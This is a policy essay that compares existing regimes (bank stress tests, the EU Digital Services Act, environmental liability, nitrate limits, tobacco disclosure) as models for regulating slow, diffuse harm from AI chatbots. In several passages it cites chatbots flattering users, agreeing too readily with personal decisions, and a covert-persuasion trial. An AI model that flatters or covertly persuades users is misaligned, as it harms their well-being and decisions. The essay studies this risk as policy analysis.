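A gap of six points gives a buffer of 1.25% of a bank's risk-weighted assets. Authorities can depart from the guide, and they can release the buffer in a crisis so that banks keep lending. But the trend rises during a long boom, which makes the gap look smaller. Tolerance monitoring has the same weakness when its baseline drifts upwards.

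Another way to look for weaknesses is a stress test, in which regulators invent a severe recession and large banks use detailed data on their loans to calculate what they would lose. In 2009 American regulators tested 19 of the largest banks and told ten of them to raise a total of about $75 billion. The exercise probably helped restore confidence, though the government was supporting the banks in other ways at the time.

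Stress tests can mislead. In July 2011, the Franco-Belgian bank Dexia easily passed a European test, with a capital ratio of 10.4% in the imagined recession against a pass mark of 5%. Less than three months later, governments had to rescue it and break it up. The test measured capital, but Dexia's immediate problem was that it could no longer borrow the short-term money it relied on.

For AI, regulators could test what would happen if a widely used model became unavailable for a week. Hospitals, banks and government offices would report which tasks they could still do without it. The test would be useful even if nobody knew whether, or how much, AI had weakened their staff's skills. It would reveal little about milder personal harms, such as flattery that makes friendships less satisfying.

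### Platforms that assess their own risks

The EU's Digital Services Act is the closest existing model for regulating slow harm from software. Its heaviest duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The duties depend on reach, so nobody has to prove harm first. These companies must assess the risks their services pose to public debate, elections, fundamental rights, public health, children and users' mental well-being. They must do this each year and before introducing features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. They must then reduce the risks and pay for independent audits. The Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover, and approved researchers can request internal data.

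In April 2024 the Commission opened a case about TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded users for watching videos. TikTok had launched the rewards in France and Spain without first submitting a risk assessment, and the Commission was concerned that they could be addictive, especially for children. TikTok suspended the programme and promised to withdraw it from the EU permanently. The Commission made the promise binding 105 days after opening the case. Regulators have rarely moved that fast against a possible slow harm, and the Commission did not have to wait for a confirmed case of addiction.

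But the missing assessment made this an easy case. It is harder to challenge a company that submits 100 pages explaining why its product is safe, because the act sets no maximum level of addiction or distortion and the company chooses most of the measurements.

### When nobody can name the polluter

The European Union's Environmental Liability Directive (*Directive 2004/35/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2004) requires polluters to repair certain kinds of damage to water, land and wildlife. It covers diffuse pollution only where officials can establish a causal link between the damage and individual operators. Its preamble says that liability is "not a suitable instrument for dealing with pollution of a widespread, diffuse character". The EU's Court of Justice has confirmed that officials must link concrete, quantifiable damage to one or more identifiable operators, according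 to CMS's *National legal framework and Directive 2004/35/EC regarding environmental liability*.

The legislators had a reasonable concern. If 300 farms drain into a river, each farmer can truthfully say that the river would still be polluted without their farm, so it would be unfair to make any one of them pay for the whole clean-up.

Few cases pass all the directive's tests. The European Commission's *Evaluation of Directive 2004/35/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) counts 1,388 reported cases from 2007 to 2013 and 599 from 2013 to the end of 2021. Changes in reporting explain part of the fall. Fifteen governments reported five or fewer cases in the whole period. Four-fifths of Danish municipalities recorded 3,114 incidents of environmental damage in about three years, yet Denmark has reported only one case under the directive since 2008.

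These figures exaggerate the effect of the diffuse-pollution clause, because the directive is not applied to some incidents for other reasons. The damage may not be significant enough, or officials may prefer their older national laws. The evaluation also describes problems of proof that would arise even when the polluter is known. Officials must compare the damaged site with how it would have been without the damage, but the Commission has no systematic data on those conditions. In Austria, a court accepted that the directive did not cover a factory's pollution of groundwater, because nobody had evidence that pollutants had entered the water after the new law took effect.

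About half of EU countries also let operators avoid paying for repairs if they were not at fault and nobody could have known of the risk at the time. That defence would be very useful to an AI developer, because the effects of a new model on a billion people are almost always unknown when it is released.

The EU's law on nitrates aims to reduce water pollution from farms without having to trace each polluter. Much of this pollution comes from fertiliser and manure that crops do not absorb. The law limits manure to 170 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare. The European Compost Network's *European Commission publishes the evaluation of the Nitrates Directive* (2026) reports that the Commission considers this limit effective. EurEau (2026), which represents water suppliers, cites estimated benefits of €10–22 billion a year and costs of €2.8–3.1 billion. But 35 years after the law's adoption, the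 European Commission's *Evaluation of the Nitrates Directive (Council Directive 91/676/EEC)* (2026) still describes farm nutrients as one of the main challenges for Europe's water.

### What tobacco companies knew

Tobacco did enormous, diffuse harm while the companies selling it held some of the best evidence of it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which informed SB 53, uses tobacco as a warning about secrecy. Research in the 1950s had linked smoking to lung cancer, and companies' own studies confirmed that it was harmful. Yet in 1954 manufacturers paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. In 1966 the United States required a warning on cigarette packs that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Companies had lobbied for that single line and opposed stronger warnings, including a skull and crossbones proposed in South Dakota. Weaker federal rules also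 overrode states' attempts to do more.

Lawsuits eventually forced the tobacco companies to release their documents. In 1998, after decades of harm, the four largest agreed to a settlement with American states and territories that would cost them an estimated $200–240 billion over its first 25 years.

The California report explicitly does not claim that AI companies have the same motives. OpenAI and Anthropic have published worrying figures about their own users though no law required it, which is some evidence against the comparison. But they chose what to measure and could stop publishing. The report concludes that transparency is not enough without independent verification, because a company can also distort evidence that is already public.

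AI's harms could be harder for outsiders to detect than tobacco's. Smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer by ten or more, so outsiders could detect the effect without the tobacco companies' help. In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill found a clear link by comparing about 700 lung-cancer patients with a similar number of other patients. If chatbots raised the risk of depression by 2%, a study of that size would miss it, and only the AI companies would have enough users to detect it.

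### What an AI version would need

Each of the four models depends on a measurable exposure, a baseline for comparison, access to data and an authority that can act on many firms.

| Model | What it measures | Compared with | Main source of data | Reach of the authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical limits | Amount of a substance in a product, in the air or on a field | Illness at lower exposure | Companies' registrations and public research | Every producer in the EU |
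| Medicines monitoring | Use of a drug | Similar people who do not take it | Doctors, patients, health records and manufacturers | Every maker of the drug |
| Financial rules | Lending and capital | A long-term trend or an imagined crisis | Compulsory reports from banks | All banks, with extra rules for large ones |
| Digital Services Act | Number of users, plus measures the company chooses | No fixed baseline | Companies, auditors and approved researchers | Many platforms, mostly one case at a time |

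The *unit of exposure* is the hardest to define, because an hour with a chatbot that fixes code is a different exposure from an hour with one that praises a user's plan to leave a partner. A better unit than hours might be the share of conversations about personal decisions in which the chatbot agrees too readily. Anthropic has already estimated this share for its own model. A regulator could set a maximum for every company, much as the EU did for chromate. But researchers would first have to show that less flattery means less harm, and in the covert-persuasion trial the effect did not grow with exposure.

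A *baseline* requires similar people who did not receive the product or feature. Developers could create one by withholding a new feature from randomly chosen users for a year. A company would need about 8 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the 2% rise in depression from the earlier example. A company with a billion users could do this, but a university could not. The comparison would be weaker if users without the feature switched to a rival's chatbot. Somebody would also have to find out who became depressed without giving the company access to medical records.

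*Usage data* are also more private than a bank's loan book. An authority may not need to read conversations if it can specify the test, inspect the code that runs it and receive only the totals. Outside researchers would still need some access to conversations to check that the software classifies them correctly.

The authority needs power over several companies at once because people move between chatbots, and no company can see what its users do elsewhere. Ten products might each add too little harm to justify action against any one of them. The EU's AI Office could probably come closest to filling this role, but it would have to require the same measurements from every company.

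REACH is also a better guide than accident law in one respect. It requires officials to consider what people would lose from a restriction, which matters for a chatbot that harms some users but may help many more.

### Three ways to design the law

One option is to widen the accident regime to cover slow harm. The best argument for this is that an authority already inspecting AI developers for catastrophic risks has the staff, the legal powers and a list of companies. It could require each safety report to include a section on cumulative harm. A similar requirement might have exposed the pollution at Miteni years earlier.

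The trouble with using accident law for slow harm is that it relies on drastic powers, such as closing a plant or suspending a model. Most people would accept such powers when a model is helping someone to make a virus. The risk of political abuse would be much greater if they were used in a dispute over whether a chatbot was distorting public debate. Inspectors would also have good reason to deal with slow harm last, because emergencies are more urgent.

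A second option is to keep accident law narrow and build a separate regime for slow harm. Europe did this for chemicals, so each law can have a trigger and timetable that suit the harm it covers. A regulator can spend two years studying an exposure without delaying an inspection for explosion risk. Kolt (2024) argues in *Algorithmic Black Swans* that AI companies have little incentive to prevent diffuse harm to society because they do not bear its costs, which is a reason for additional rules. Kolt wants regulators to anticipate such risks, use several approaches at once and experiment, but does not propose one finished regime.

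But the second regime may arrive too late. If officials had begun a typical REACH restriction when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it would take effect in mid-2028, and by then the product they had studied would have disappeared. The second regime may also never arrive, because legislators who have passed an accident law may feel that they have dealt with AI.

A third option is to rely on general law and on society's ability to cope. Consumer, employment, medical and discrimination law already apply to many uses of AI, and the people who enforce them know those fields. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute supports part of this view, arguing that harm comes from interactions between technology, organisations and people, so testing models alone will miss much of it. Hurricane Katrina, which killed nearly 1,400 people, also had more than one cause. The United States then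 spent $14.5 billion on flood defences around New Orleans, but weakened public services had contributed to the disaster too. The essay recommends that organisations that use AI assess particular uses instead of systemic risks, with more help from outside experts. Kapoor and colleagues also emphasise resilience, which has the great advantage of not requiring anyone to predict the next harm or identify its cause.

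General law, however, often requires the victim or an official to prove who caused the damage, which is difficult when harm is diffuse. Resilience also costs money, and a company that pays for it may lose business to one that does not. Banks had good reason to want a stable financial system before 2008, but many held too little capital, and regulators had to make them hold more.
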